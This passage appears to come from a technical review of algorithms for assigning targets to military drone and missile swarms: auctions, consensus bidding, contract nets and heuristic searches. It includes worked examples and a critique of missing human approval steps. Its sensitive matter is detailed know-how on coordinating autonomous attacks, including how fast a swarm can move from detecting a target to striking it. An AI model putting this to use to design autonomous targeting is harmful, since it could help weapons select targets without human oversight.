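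Ji, Wang and colleagues, from Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Shanghai Institute of Satellite Engineering, apply an auction to air defence in *A Robust and Low-Load Target Assignment Method for Heterogeneous Missile Swarms* (*Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, 2026). In their scenario, a group of missiles intercepts a swarm of fast-manoeuvring drones. The missiles have a limited communication range, so the method divides them into changing clusters and holds auctions at several levels, with rules to resolve conflicts.

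Ji and colleagues recalculate the assignment only when the features of the enemy swarm indicate that the situation has changed significantly, whereas many online methods do so at fixed intervals. This saves messages and avoids delays. In their simulations, the missiles intercepted better than under the distributed methods used for comparison and nearly as well as under a central method. The targets are the attacking swarm's drones, and the paper's abstract does not give the source of the scores. In terms of the six decision points, software decides both the pairing and when to change it. Someone must permit this beforehand, when activating the defence.

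Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) also address communication overhead in *Dynamic Task Planning Method for Unmanned Swarm Based on Auction Mechanism*. The researchers, from the North Automatic Control Technology Institute in Taiyuan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, combine an auction for dividing resources with a consensus method and draw on the behaviour of biological swarms. Their abstract describes general task planning and does not identify a person or a sensor as the source of the tasks or scores.

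In *Multi-UAV Task Allocation for Post-Disaster Rescue Based on an Improved Auction Algorithm*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), also at Shenyang Ligong University, apply the same method to civilian work, dividing reconnaissance tasks among drones after a disaster. Each drone uses dynamic programming to find its best sequence of tasks, which becomes its opening bid. A price update then resolves overlaps where drones have chosen the same tasks. The tasks are places to inspect, and their scores are based on the time needed to inspect them, given the drones' endurance, the terrain and obstacles to flight.

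### Lost messages and split networks

Suppose A and B run CBBA but the radio fails before they can compare records. Both go to task 1, leaving task 2 undone, and the swarm scores at most 10 instead of 13. If the tasks are targets, both drones attack the same one and the other escapes.

A late message does less harm than a lost one. Bertsekas notes that bidders can work from outdated prices, and that he and Castañon proved a fully asynchronous version of the auction valid. In the price auction above, B could miss A's first bid, start from a price of zero and still raise the price of task 1 to 6.25. Once A hears of that price, it moves to task 2 as before, unless it has already stopped listening.

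Lyu and colleagues tested this danger. In their method, a drone treats the auction as finished when its tables have not changed for a set number of checks, equal to η (eta) times the size of the network. They ran five drones against five targets and activated the drones one at a time in random order to imitate delays. With η = 2, all ten runs gave a wrong assignment. With η = 10, all ten were correct, but the drones needed many more calculations. Ten runs is a small sample, since a method that failed a quarter of the time would still succeed ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. The test also covers only delays in a network that stays connected, and Lyu and colleagues leave drones that join or drop out to future work.

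In any auction where the highest bid on record wins, a crashed drone's winning bid can remain in the other drones' records and keep them from taking over its task. Algorithms therefore need a way to withdraw old claims without deleting valid ones. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) uses as a benchmark a consensus auction in which a release message clears only the outdated claim it matches and cannot erase a stronger competing bid. But a crashed drone can't send a release message, so the others also need a rule for when to disregard its last bid.

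Sending fewer messages reduces congestion, which is one cause of lost messages. Sao and colleagues, who work in India and Norway, have a drone broadcast only when its list of bids or winners changes. In simulations with 5 to 50 drones, this cut the number of broadcasts by up to 52 percent. Their proof that the method gives the same result as ordinary CBBA assumes a fixed, connected network. The method is risky on unreliable links because a drone whose lists have stopped changing does not repeat a broadcast that its neighbours missed.

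Some recent work builds on another distributed method, the performance-impact algorithm. It moves a task from one drone to another when the first would gain more by dropping it than the second would lose by adding it. For example, if the aim is to keep the sum of all arrival times low, and dropping a task would cut drone A's total by 12 minutes while adding it would raise drone B's by 7, the task moves to B and the swarm's total falls by 5 minutes. Like CBBA, the method needs information to spread through the whole swarm before the drones can agree.

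*CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) adapts it to a swarm that may stay split for most of a mission. In its rescue scenario, drones deliver medicine or food and can communicate over only 250 metres. Separate groups may therefore unknowingly choose the same distant task. When the groups meet, an ordinary auction compares only the current bids and ignores how far each drone has already flown, so a drone may lose its task near the end of the trip and be too late for any other.

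Instead of waiting for agreement, the drones in CC-OPI start flying and revise their plans when a neighbour comes into range or leaves it, when they finish a task, and at regular intervals. Each drone multiplies the cost of a new task by a penalty that grows with the task's distance from the drone's starting position:

penalty = 1 + λ × d^γ

Here d is that distance as a fraction of the map's diagonal, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ sets how steeply it rises. With λ and γ both set to 1, the penalty multiplies the cost of a task half a diagonal away by 1.5. The drones thus tend to stay in their own areas even when they cannot communicate. The penalty disappears for an unattended task close to its deadline, so that a drone from another area can take it. Drones that meet also merge their lists of completed tasks.

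Another rule locks a task once a drone is carrying it out or is on its final approach, for example within 50 metres, so that no other drone can take the task by outbidding it. The rule prevents wasted trips in a rescue, but a swarm that used it in an attack would need to let a person cancel a locked task.

In Liu and Zhang's simulations, the drones reached about 80 percent of the tasks on time. That was about seven percentage points more than with the ordinary performance-impact algorithm and CBBA when the drones could also replan in flight, and about 20 points more than with methods that settle the whole plan before departure. It was still several points less than the two ordinary algorithms achieved with full communication. The procedure also required more messages and caused some duplicated travel. Liu and Zhang prove that the procedure ends and that a task can change hands only a limited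 number of times, but they do not show that the swarm will agree before the deadlines, which no algorithm can guarantee while the network stays split.

*A distributed task allocation method for heterogeneous UAVs* (Yan and Xia, 2025), which the Beijing Institute of Technology lists among its research, also builds on the performance-impact algorithm. It changes how drones take on tasks and resolve conflicts, and it divides the work into clusters. In the paper's simulations, the drones needed fewer rounds and messages to agree, and more tasks received the resources they required. If a task is new or too large for one drone, several drones form a group. The method takes new tasks as inputs, so a person or another system must first decide whether a newly found object is a task.

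## Contract-net bidding and targets found in flight

Drones in a contract net also bid for tasks, but each task has a single tendering drone that announces it, collects the bids and picks the winner. Any drone can take this role, so the swarm can start a new round of bidding as soon as a drone finds a target that was not on the list at launch.

### Announcement, bid and award

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed the method for networks of computers that share work without a central controller. Smith was at Canada's Defence Research Establishment Atlantic, and his example was a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. In his terms, the computer that hands out a task is its manager, and the computer that carries it out is a contractor. A computer can manage one task and be a contractor for another at the same time. The two agree on a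 contract in three steps:

1. The manager announces the task, with a brief description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. Each idle computer ranks the announcements for which it is eligible and can bid on the one that suits it best.
3. The manager ranks the bids. It awards the contract as soon as a bid is good enough, or it can take the best bid at the deadline.

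A contractor can also divide its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager itself. Swarm researchers use this to build a hierarchy in which a leader invites bids from groups and each group invites bids from its own drones.

Many later descriptions add a fourth step, signing, in which the manager and the winner confirm the contract. Smith left it out because bids in his protocol are binding. A computer that wins two contracts puts the second in a queue. Letting winners refuse would avoid double awards, but it would require at least one more message per contract. Queuing works well for calculations, but a drone that can attack only once cannot queue a second attack, so it must either have only one open bid at a time or be able to decline an award.

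In a contract net, only the tendering drone has to keep track of the highest bids, and it chooses the winner, whereas under CBBA every drone has to track them. With ten possible bidders, a task takes at most one announcement, ten bids and one award. Contractor failures are also easier to handle because, as Smith points out, a manager can detect that its contractor has failed and announce the task again. But the tendering drone must be able to reach the bidders, and if it crashes before the award, the task stays open until another drone announces it.

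The result also depends on the order in which tasks are announced. In the earlier auction example, drone A scores 10 on task 1 and 8 on task 2, while drone B scores 9 and 3, and each can take only one task. If the tendering drone announces task 1 first, A wins it and B is left with task 2, for a total of 13. If it announces task 2 first, A outbids B 8 to 3, and B then takes task 1, for a total of 17.

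Smith doubted that a single number could convey a task's importance to bidders, because they would all have to agree on what matters and importance would have to be one-dimensional. The weapon-target assignment problem makes this assumption by giving each target one value.

Two other messages in Smith's protocol would be useful in an attack. A manager can terminate a contract, and the contractor must then stop work on the task and on everything it has subcontracted. An officer's order to call off one target could travel down the same chain. A contractor can also send an interim report and suspend its work until the manager tells it to continue, so a drone could report what it has seen and wait for permission before attacking.

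### Early Chinese work on combat drones

Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology applied the contract net to combat drones in the mid-2000s. In *Distributed Cooperative Mission Control Based on Contract Mechanism*, Long, Chen and Shen (2007) wanted to overcome the limits of central control without giving it up entirely. Their drones operate at different levels of autonomy "under the supervision of the mission control station" and use the contract net to assign tasks among themselves as the situation changes. Conditional contracts coordinate the tasks during execution, and a network of time constraints synchronises joint manoeuvres. Supervision can mean anything from confirming each award to only watching the mission.

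A companion paper, *Distributed Task Allocation & Coordination Technique of Multiple UCAVs for Cooperative Tasks* (Long, Shen and colleagues, 2007), extended the contract net so that drones consider the time constraints between tasks while they tender and bid. For example, if an attack has to follow a reconnaissance pass, a drone can take this into account before it bids. The team also designed a second kind of negotiation for drones whose tasks are related. They modelled both kinds as Petri nets, diagrams that show which steps can follow which, to check that the negotiations run correctly and produce a feasible plan.

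*Cooperative task assignment method of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle formation* (2010), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, applied contract-net bidding to formations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The model includes task priorities and can assign tasks before or during the mission.

### From a sighting to an attack

*Distributed Grouping Cooperative Dynamic Task Assignment Method of UAV Swarm* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), also from Northwestern Polytechnical, applies the contract net to a swarm that scouts and attacks targets in "complex and uncertain combat scenarios". The drones fly in groups, each with its own leader, and a top leader coordinates the groups.

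For targets known at the start, the bidding has two levels. The top leader invites bids on each target from the group leaders it can reach. Each group leader passes the reconnaissance and attack subtasks to its followers. Every follower checks which subtasks it can perform, calculates a bid for each possible sequence and picks the best. The group leader uses these results to make the group's bid, and the top leader awards the target to the group with the highest bid.

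Bidding can restart each time a drone fails or detects a new target during the mission. The group leader offers a failed drone's tasks to other groups only if no drone in its own group can take them over. A drone that detects a new target reports it to its group leader, which invites the other groups to bid on it. Each group holds an internal round to work out its bid, then bids against the others.

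Qin and colleagues simulated a swarm of 11 drones with six known targets, and the swarm found two more targets, T7 and T8, in flight. Two of the drones could both scout and attack, while each of the others could do only one. No drone could take more than two tasks.

| | T8 | T7 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 109.1 s, by drone 5 | 237.9 s, by drone 8 |
| Start of reconnaissance | 155.8 s, by drone 4 | 271.0 s, by drone 8 |
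| Start of attack | 175.8 s, by drone 6 | 291.0 s, by drone 3 |
| Time from discovery to attack | 66.7 s | 53.1 s |

In both cases, the group that found the target also won the bidding for it. Drone 5 detected T8 on its way to scout another target. It kept to its plan, and drone 4 scouted T8. Drone 3 had no task until the swarm found T7.

Each target in the simulation has a time window for reconnaissance and another for attack, and every task in the published plan starts when its window opens. The times from discovery to attack therefore depend on how the windows were set and do not measure how fast the swarm can react.

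The new targets did not change the plan for the six old ones, because the drones had room to add the new tasks to their existing plans. After T7 and T8, all four scouting drones had reached their limit of two tasks. With some methods, new targets do change earlier assignments. In the earlier example of the best division of three drones, adding a third target took one drone away from the first.

The designer of a consensus auction has to decide how much of the existing assignment to reopen when a new task appears. *A Hybrid Method to Solve the Multi-UAV Dynamic Task Assignment Problem* (2025) lists several strategies, from "no reset", in which the drones keep the tasks they already have, to "full reset", in which they bid for every task again. The published plan for T7 and T8 resembles the result of "no reset". That strategy disturbs the old assignments least, but it can miss a better overall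 division of tasks.

### The missing approval step

Qin and colleagues list a seven-step procedure in which all the participants are drones. No step calls for a person's approval, and none corresponds to Smith's interim report, after which a contractor waits for permission to continue. Detecting an object is enough to start the bidding, so the procedure does not separate finding an object from deciding that it is a target. The swarm also awards the reconnaissance and the attack in the same negotiation, before any drone has carried out the reconnaissance. If a real swarm followed these steps, it would itself select T7 and T8, in the ICRC's sense of "select".

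A group leader could send the report to an officer at a command post and start the bidding only after a reply, without changing the bidding rules. Whether this is practical depends on how much time the officer has. Drone 3 needs about 41 seconds to fly from its starting point to T7 at its constant speed, so it has to leave about 12 seconds after the discovery to attack at 291.0 seconds. An officer who had to approve the target before the bidding began would therefore have less than 12 seconds. If the drone set out at once and the officer decided during its flight, the officer would have up to 53 seconds. An officer who wanted to see the reconnaissance results first would have at most 20 seconds, because drone 8 starts scouting T7 only at 271.0 seconds. The attack window stays open for another 25 seconds after the planned attack time, so the drone could still attack after a short delay.

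These figures come from a small simulated case, but any design of this kind involves the same choice of whether approval comes before the bidding, before departure or just before the attack. Later approval gives the officer more information, but the drones have committed more time and fuel by then.

### Failures and computing time

In a separate test, the drone assigned to scout targets T2 and T6 fails. Qin and colleagues report the bids of four possible replacements.

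| Task | Drone 2 (group 1) | Drone 4 (group 1) | Drone 3 (group 2) | Drone 8 (group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout T2 | 10.72 | 30.88 | −106.49 | −48.62 |
| Scout T6 | −6.74 | 21.83 | −2.77 | 52.89 |

Drone 4, from the failed drone's own group, wins T2. It already had one task, so T2 brings it to its limit of two, which would explain why T6 goes to drone 8 in the other group. The two drones in group 2 submit negative bids for T2, which suggests that the drawbacks of sending them would outweigh the task's value to the swarm. This reassignment involves only targets that were already on the list.

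The team also compared the contract net's computing time with that of ant-colony search, which improves trial solutions over many rounds.

| Drones | Targets | Contract net | Ant-colony search, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.66 s | 41.5 s |
| 150 | 10 | 1.85 s | 74.9 s |
| 250 | 10 | 1.98 s | 112.5 s |
| 150 | 20 | 3.50 s | 124.1 s |
| 150 | 25 | 5.30 s | 179.0 s |

The contract net was 25 times as fast with 50 drones and about 57 times as fast with 250. The gap depends partly on the choice of 50 rounds, since fewer rounds would have taken less time. The times also do not show which method found the better assignment.

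When Qin and colleagues made the swarm five times larger, the contract net took only about a fifth longer. They added the drones in groups of ten, and each group works out its own bid. The number of targets had a much larger effect. With 150 drones, increasing the targets from 10 to 25 nearly tripled the time. This fits the criticism by Wang, Lv and Yan (2023), in *A Two-Stage Distributed Task Assignment Algorithm Based on Contract Net Protocol*, that Qin's method assigns tasks one by one and so becomes inefficient when there are many tasks.

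### New targets from outside the swarm

Wang and colleagues, two of whom are at the Naval University of Engineering in Wuhan, consider ship-launched drones that only carry out reconnaissance. Early-warning aircraft or ships may find new targets for them during the mission. Because the drones do not add targets to the list themselves, a person outside the swarm could decide what goes on it. The model does not require this, since software on the aircraft or ship could also send new targets automatically.

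The drone nearest the centre of the formation acts as the tendering drone, and the role passes to another as the drones move. To save messages, the tendering drone first calculates its own cost for the task and includes this figure in the announcement. Other drones bid only if their cost is lower. If the tendering drone's cost is 12 and the others' costs are 9, 14 and 20, only the drone with a cost of 9 bids.

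If several new targets have no time window, the tendering drone allocates them together. It collects from each drone the distance between its planned route and each target, then offers each target first to the drone whose route passes closest. It allocates targets with time windows in a second stage, starting with the one whose window closes first. This order reduces the risk that a target added later will delay a drone so much that it misses a window already in its schedule.

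In one test, the windows rule out a shorter route. The swarm loses a drone after 1,200 seconds, and two others take over its three remaining targets. One of the two could save distance by visiting the new target before one already on its route. But it would then start scouting the old target at about 1,625 seconds, after that target's window had closed at 1,600, so the algorithm chooses the longer route.

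### Selling, swapping and dropping tasks

Drones can also use a contract net to trade tasks they already hold. *A Dynamic Task Scheduling Method for Multiple UAVs* (Zhang, Liu and Wu, 2022) uses three kinds of contract to do this. Zhang works at the National University of Defense Technology, and Liu and Wu work at Central South University.

The paper presents the method as a contribution to disaster relief, for drones that restore communications, deliver supplies and map damage after an earthquake or flood. However, each task's score includes a penalty for risk, which covers the chance of "being discovered by hostile weapon threats". In one example, a drone that took on an emergency task would be easy for the enemy to detect. The paper also mentions military and civil uses of such research. The method could therefore work in either setting, depending on what the tasks and rewards represent.

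The score combines three measures:

U = α × F + β × D + γ × M, with α + β + γ = 1

F is the net profit, the task's reward after deductions for the flight and the risk. D is higher when the task takes less time to allocate, and M is higher when the drone has few tasks. The weights α, β and γ set how much each measure counts. The algorithm takes the rewards as inputs.

In a buy-sell contract, a drone passes a task to the highest bidder. The published formula gives the value of a sale as the buyer's gain plus the task's worth to the seller. It should subtract the seller's term to show the benefit to the swarm. The same bidder wins either way, because the seller's term is equal for all bidders, but the sum does not show whether the sale is worthwhile.

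A swap contract lets a drone exchange tasks with another drone that has no room for a new task unless it gives one up. In the example of drones A and B, a swap can correct the result of an unlucky order of announcements. If A has task 1 and B has task 2, the total score is 13. Swapping the tasks lowers A's score from 10 to 8 but raises B's from 3 to 9, for a total of 17.

In a replacement contract, a drone abandons a task to take a more valuable one. In one simulation, none of the drones could fit in a new task with a reward of 88, so one drone gave up a task worth 18 to take it. The total reward of that drone's tasks rose from 202 to 272. No other drone took over the abandoned task.

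A sale or swap contract changes which drone attacks a target, but the target still has a drone. A replacement contract can remove a target from the plan because the swarm has found a more valuable one. If an officer chose the old target and a drone found the new one, the software has overridden part of the officer's choice without changing the target list. An officer who allows a swarm to reassign drones may be thinking only of sales and swaps, not replacements.

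Zhang and colleagues simulated three drones with ten initial tasks and tested emergency tasks, a new obstacle and a failed drone. The reported calculations took between 0.0005 and 0.005 seconds on a desktop computer. The tests are too small to show how the method would work in a large swarm. None of the tests needed a swap contract, and the team did not run a competing method on the same cases. Wang and colleagues expect the method to slow down with many targets, because few of the combinations it tries are feasible.

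Zhang and colleagues also assume that the drones are honest, that they send accurate information and that no message is lost. Honesty is a reasonable assumption for drones with the same owner, but accuracy is less certain. A drone with a faulty fuel gauge could win a distant task and never reach it. An enemy that imitated a drone could outbid the others for every target and then attack none of the targets. The assumption that no message is lost is even harder to meet in combat.

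### Units cut off from command

*Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2025) proposes a version of the contract net for a battlefield where the enemy may have disrupted the command structure. Combat units have to form company-level groups on their own and divide the tasks among them. The paper does not identify these units as drones, but it cites contract-net research from 2023 on loitering munitions and on distributed target assignment.

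The method first sets the number of groups. It tries several numbers and measures how far the units are from the centres of their groups. More groups always allow shorter distances, so the method uses the number beyond which another group would shorten them only slightly. It then assigns each unit to the nearest centre, recalculates the centres and repeats these two steps until the groups no longer change.

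The groups then bid for tasks, with bids that reflect attack strength, defence and value. Next, the units in each group bid for the tasks their group has won, and a load-balancing factor discourages any unit from taking too many. Finally, the units hold a second round for tasks that nobody has taken and exchange tasks whose harm would outweigh their benefit.

The published example has 12 units and 20 tasks. Over six runs, the method's average score was about 29 percent higher than an ordinary contract net without groups, although in one run the difference was less than 4 percent. In a second set of six runs, the average was about 78 percent higher, but the ordinary contract net was not always a strong baseline there. In one of those runs it scored 6,319, while a random allocation scored 11,046 and the new method scored 14,538.

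Each task has a value and a priority from 1 to 10. If the command structure fails after the units have received the task list, they can still work through it, provided their instructions let them act without new orders. If every attack needed an officer's approval, the groups could still form and divide the tasks, but they would have to regain contact with command before attacking. That delay would lengthen the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, which the method is meant to shorten.

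## Heuristic search for an assignment

A heuristic search starts with complete assignments, often random ones, and improves them by trial and error, whereas an auction or a contract net builds an assignment one bid at a time. The search writes each assignment as a string of numbers, scores the string with a formula called the fitness function, then changes the string and scores it again.

In the example of three drones and two targets worth 10 and 6, the string 1-1-2 assigns drones 1 and 2 to the first target and drone 3 to the second. Each drone has a success probability of 0.5, so the expected surviving value is 5.5. A mutation, or random change to one of the numbers, might turn the string into 1-2-2. This raises the expected surviving value to 6.5, so the search discards the new string. Because the search only compares scores, the same program works with almost any scoring formula, including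 ones with flight paths and time windows.

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. In the earlier example of two strong drones, three weak ones and two targets worth 64 each, the rule of marginal returns ended with a total of 2.5, although 2 was possible. Written as a list of each drone's target, with the strong drones first, that assignment is 1-2-1-1-2. Changing any single number leaves the total at 2.5 or makes it worse. For example, moving the first strong drone to the second target raises it to 4.25. The best assignment, 2-2-1-1-1, differs in two places, so the search has to change both at once or pass through a worse assignment. Researchers call an assignment where the search gets stuck in this way a local optimum, and many of the methods below are attempts to escape one.

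### Genetic, particle-swarm and ant-colony search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings and combines pairs of them to make new ones. For example, 1-1-1 leaves 7.25 and 2-1-2 leaves 6.5. If they exchange their last numbers, which is called a crossover, they produce 1-1-2 and 2-1-1, which both leave 5.5. Better strings are more likely to become parents, but worse ones usually have some chance too, which helps the population escape local optima.

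If each drone can do several tasks, the string must also give their order. *A Benchmark for Multi-UAV Task Assignment of an Extended Team Orienteering Problem* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses one string to list all the targets and another to divide the list into a section for each drone. With five targets and two drones, the list 3-1-5-2-4 and a cut after the second number send one drone to targets 3 and 1 and the other to 5, 2 and 4, in that order. The team works at the National University of Defense Technology and three aerospace institutes in Beijing.

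In particle-swarm optimisation, each trial solution is a particle with a position and a velocity. In every round, it moves partly towards the best position it has found and partly towards the best that any particle has found. For example, if a particle is at (1.2, 1.4, 1.3), which rounds to 1-1-1, and the best one is at (1.0, 1.2, 1.8), which rounds to 1-1-2, moving halfway takes the particle to (1.1, 1.3, 1.55) and changes its assignment to 1-1-2. The method suits continuous quantities better than target numbers, because moving halfway from target 1 to target 3 gives target 2, which may be nowhere near either. One remedy is a binary version, in which each number represents a yes-or-no choice, such as whether drone 1 attacks target 3.

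Ant-colony optimisation builds each assignment step by step. A simulated ant chooses at random, but favours options that look good in themselves or carry a strong trail from earlier ants. If drone 3's probability of choosing a target is proportional to the target's value multiplied by its trail strength, then with equal trails it picks the second target with a probability of 6/16, or 0.375. If that trail doubles because assignments with drone 3 on the second target score well, the probability rises to 12/22, or about 0.55. The trails fade over time, so a lucky early find does not determine the result.

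Xiao and colleagues compared the three methods on cases with 5 drones and 30 targets, 10 and 60, and 15 and 90. They drew ten sets of random data for each size and ran every method ten times on each set. All three collected similar rewards, although ant-colony search did best on the largest cases and worst on the smallest. The genetic algorithm was the fastest and ant-colony search the slowest, but the times depend partly on when each method stops. The genetic algorithm stopped after 500 rounds without a change in its best score, while the particle swarm scored a fixed number of assignments for each size, from about 92,000 for the smallest to about 865,000 for the largest.

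### Wolf packs and pigeons

Chinese groups have added many variants that borrow from other animals. In a wolf-pack search, scouts look for better solutions, the wolf with the best one becomes the leader, and the others move towards it and search its surroundings more finely. Lu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Multi-population parallel wolf pack algorithm for task assignment of UAV swarm*, note that this usually takes too long, and divide the pack into smaller ones that search in parallel. An earlier Beihang paper, *Task assignment of UAV swarm based on wolf pack algorithm* (2020), adds rules from genetic and particle-swarm methods. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Naval University of Engineering in Wuhan apply a multi-population search to reconnaissance in *A two-stage multi-population wolf pack algorithm for task allocation*.

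Haibin Duan of Beihang proposed pigeon-inspired optimisation in 2014. The simulated pigeons first head roughly for the best solution found so far. Later, the worse half drops out in each round and the rest move towards their shared centre, so the search narrows quickly. *Heterogeneous UAV Swarm Task Allocation via Hierarchy Tolerance Pigeon-Inspired Optimization* (Zheng, Duan and Sun, 2024) adds ranks among the pigeons to plan for a swarm with three types of drone. *Discrete Pigeon Inspired Simulated Annealing Algorithm and Contract Net Algorithm* (Liu, Han and colleagues) combines the method with contract-net bidding and with simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on and fewer as the search proceeds.

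Researchers continue to publish search algorithms modelled on new animals. *Multi-strategy fusion seagull optimization algorithm for multi-UAV cooperative task allocation*, published by Wang, Xing and colleagues in *Acta Automatica Sinica* in October 2026, uses one based on seagulls. The choice of animal affects how the search moves from one trial solution to the next, but not which targets are on the list or how much they are worth.

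### Three recent designs

In a hyper-heuristic, the program chooses which rules to use. At the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Yuan, Chen and colleagues built one that represents each plan in three layers: the sequence of tasks, the drone for each task, and the waiting time before each task. For example, tasks 2-1-3 with drones A-A-B and waits 0-5-0 mean that drone A does task 2, waits five minutes, and then does task 1, while drone B does task 3. The waits let drones arrive together or meet a time window.

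The program has several ways of changing a plan and uses the successful ones more often, which the team calls energy learning. Under a simple version of such a rule, if swapping two tasks had improved the plan 30 times and reversing a sequence 10 times, the program would choose a swap three times out of four. A directed graph, with arrows from each task to those that must follow it, helps correct the order and timing. *Energy learning hyper-heuristic algorithm for cooperative task assignment of heterogeneous UAVs* (2026), a January summary from the publisher KeAi, reports that the method found better plans faster than particle-swarm and grey-wolf searches, but gives no figures for the size of the advantage. The team tested the method in simulation and with real drones indoors.

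*A Two-Stage Multi-UAV Task Allocation Approach Based on Graph Theory* (2025), from the National University of Defense Technology, begins with an immune algorithm, a relative of the genetic algorithm that also keeps useful pieces of earlier solutions. This stage divides the targets among the drones to shorten the total path, shorten the longest path any one drone flies, and handle high-priority targets early. These aims conflict, since giving every target to one drone might save distance but would take too long. The algorithm therefore returns several plans, none of which is better than another on all three counts. The second stage uses graph theory to link units that detect, decide and act into a loop for each target or group of targets.

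In the test case, 18 "red" units face 6 "blue" ones, and the search found six such plans. The two that divided the work most evenly had total path lengths of 308 and 314, while most solutions were between 220 and 260. The paper describes the work as protective, but its examples of targets include a ground command centre. The model scores a command link by the unit's decision-making ability and the quality of its communications, and these numbers would be the same whether an officer or a program made the decisions.

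*Multi-UAVs task assignment method considering expected destruction probability of target* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid sending too many drones to one target. Reconnaissance drones track incoming targets and guide attack drones to them. A target's probability of destruction is the probability that at least one drone tracks it multiplied by the probability that an attack then succeeds. Once this reaches a required level, the program assigns no more drones to that target.

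The three-drone example shows the effect, leaving out the tracking. If the required probability is 0.75, the first target gets two drones and the second gets one, as before. If it is 0.5, one drone on each target is enough and the third stays free, but the expected surviving value is 8 instead of 5.5.

Zhou and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that follows the rule of marginal returns. The GA in its name, GA-MMR, stands for "greedy algorithm", not "genetic algorithm". They chose this method because they considered random trial and error too slow and imprecise. Their largest case had 200 reconnaissance drones, 160 attack drones and 80 targets.

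| Required probability | Expected destroyed value | Lowest probability for any target | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier method) | 59,979 | 0.98 | 46.9 s |
| 0.95 | 59,949 | 0.98 | 44.2 s |
| 0.90 | 57,292 | 0.90 | 34.3 s |
| 0.85 | 54,104 | 0.86 | 25.0 s |

At 0.85, the expected destroyed value falls by about a tenth. The published efficiency scores imply that the swarm needs only about half as many drones, because the last drones sent to a target add little.

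A second rule spreads the drones more evenly. In a case with 60 of each kind of drone and 60 targets, the older method assigned no drones to two targets because the drones could destroy more value elsewhere. The new rule sent drones to both, which lowered the expected destroyed value by only 0.1 percent. But it would have done so even if a planner had given those two targets low values on purpose.

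### Central computing and claims of real-time use

Most of these searches run centrally, which Bi and colleagues see as a weakness. But if each drone runs its own copy, the drones can arrive at different assignments because the search is random.

In the example, the strings 1-1-2 and 2-1-1 each leave a surviving target value of 5.5. If drones 1 and 2 follow the first plan and drone 3 follows the second, all three attack the first target and 7.25 survives. To follow the same plan, the drones would have to start from identical data and random numbers, or one of them would have to send its plan to the rest.

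Heuristic search is also better suited to pre-assignment because it can take far longer to compute than a contract net. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Allocation of Multiple UAVs Based on Improved A-QCDPSO* (2022), observe that most existing methods concentrate on pre-assignment, and add a market mechanism to a particle swarm algorithm so that tasks can be reassigned during the mission. Repeated searches can also send drones back and forth, since each may return a different plan of about the same quality. *Dynamic Discrete Pigeon-Inspired Optimization for Multi-UAV Cooperative Search-Attack Mission Planning* (2021), from Beihang and the Southern University of Science and Technology, has a rule for accepting new solutions, which prevents frequent switching. Its method assigns tasks centrally and generates flight paths in a distributed way.

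Several teams nevertheless describe their methods as fit for real-time use, but they mean very different things by it. The two-stage method from the National University of Defense Technology took 555.5 seconds for 100 rounds of search on a desktop computer, plus 1.34 seconds for the loops. The paper calls this suitable for "real-time mission-critical applications" because the whole cycle takes less than ten minutes. Zhou and colleagues also consider their times, up to about 44 seconds, fast enough. Peng and Duan also aim at real-time reconnaissance in *Dynamic Reconnaissance Task Planning for Multi-UAV Based on Learning-Enhanced Pigeon-Inspired Optimization*, and simulated new tasks and a failed drone.

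Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University argue in *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* that heavy reliance on heuristic algorithms makes planning too slow. They group nearby tasks, then use simple matching rules, with hardly any repeated improvement. A planning run takes about 0.0003 seconds, nearly two million times shorter than the ten-minute cycle, although the two teams solve different problems. The paths are 9.57 percent longer than those from simulated annealing, but planning is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

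A faster search increases the pressure to skip human review of the plan. An officer's one-minute check adds little to a search that takes ten minutes, but it accounts for nearly all of the delay when the search takes less than a thousandth of a second.

There is little evidence of onboard computing. The indoor flights with the hyper-heuristic show that real drones can carry out its plans, but another computer may have produced them. *Energy learning algorithm boosts complex UAV swarm tasking*, a trade-press report (Seibo, 2026), lists distributed or partly decentralised control among the team's next steps, which suggests that the present version is centralised.

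### Value judgements in the fitness function

The fitness function is part of the third of the six decision points, the objective and constraints, and it also includes the target values. The search favors assignments that score higher on this function, so anyone who sets one of its weights can change which targets the swarm attacks.

Suppose the function multiplies the total flight distance by a weight and adds the surviving value, and the search minimises the result. In the three-drone example, say 1-1-2 requires 30 kilometres of flight and 1-1-1 requires 20.

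| Weight on distance | Score of 1-1-2 | Score of 1-1-1 | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 + 3 = 8.5 | 7.25 + 2 = 9.25 | 1-1-2 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 + 6 = 11.5 | 7.25 + 4 = 11.25 | 1-1-1 |

Doubling the weight leaves the second target unattacked, even though its value is unchanged and it is still on the list. An engineer who raised the weight to save fuel might never notice that the target had been dropped.

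The papers differ in how they value targets. Xiao and colleagues draw rewards at random, as do Zhou and colleagues, who use values between 500 and 1,000 and treat a target's value as the threat it poses. The two-stage method takes priority levels as inputs, along with positions from reconnaissance, but has no procedure for setting those levels. Zheng and colleagues describe an objective made up of flight distance and task time, with no term for a target's importance. Random values are reasonable for testing a solver, but none of these papers argues that one kind of target should be worth more than another.

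Some methods calculate the values or the weights. *Multi-UAV cooperative air combat target assignment method*, a preprint that uses a binary particle swarm, weights threat factors in two ways. In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare the factors in pairs, and the program turns their judgements into weights. The entropy method uses only the data and gives more weight to factors that differ more between targets. If all enemy aircraft carry the same weapons, the weapons get no weight, however dangerous they are. Entropy weights therefore help to rank the aircraft, but they cannot show whether any of them is worth attacking.

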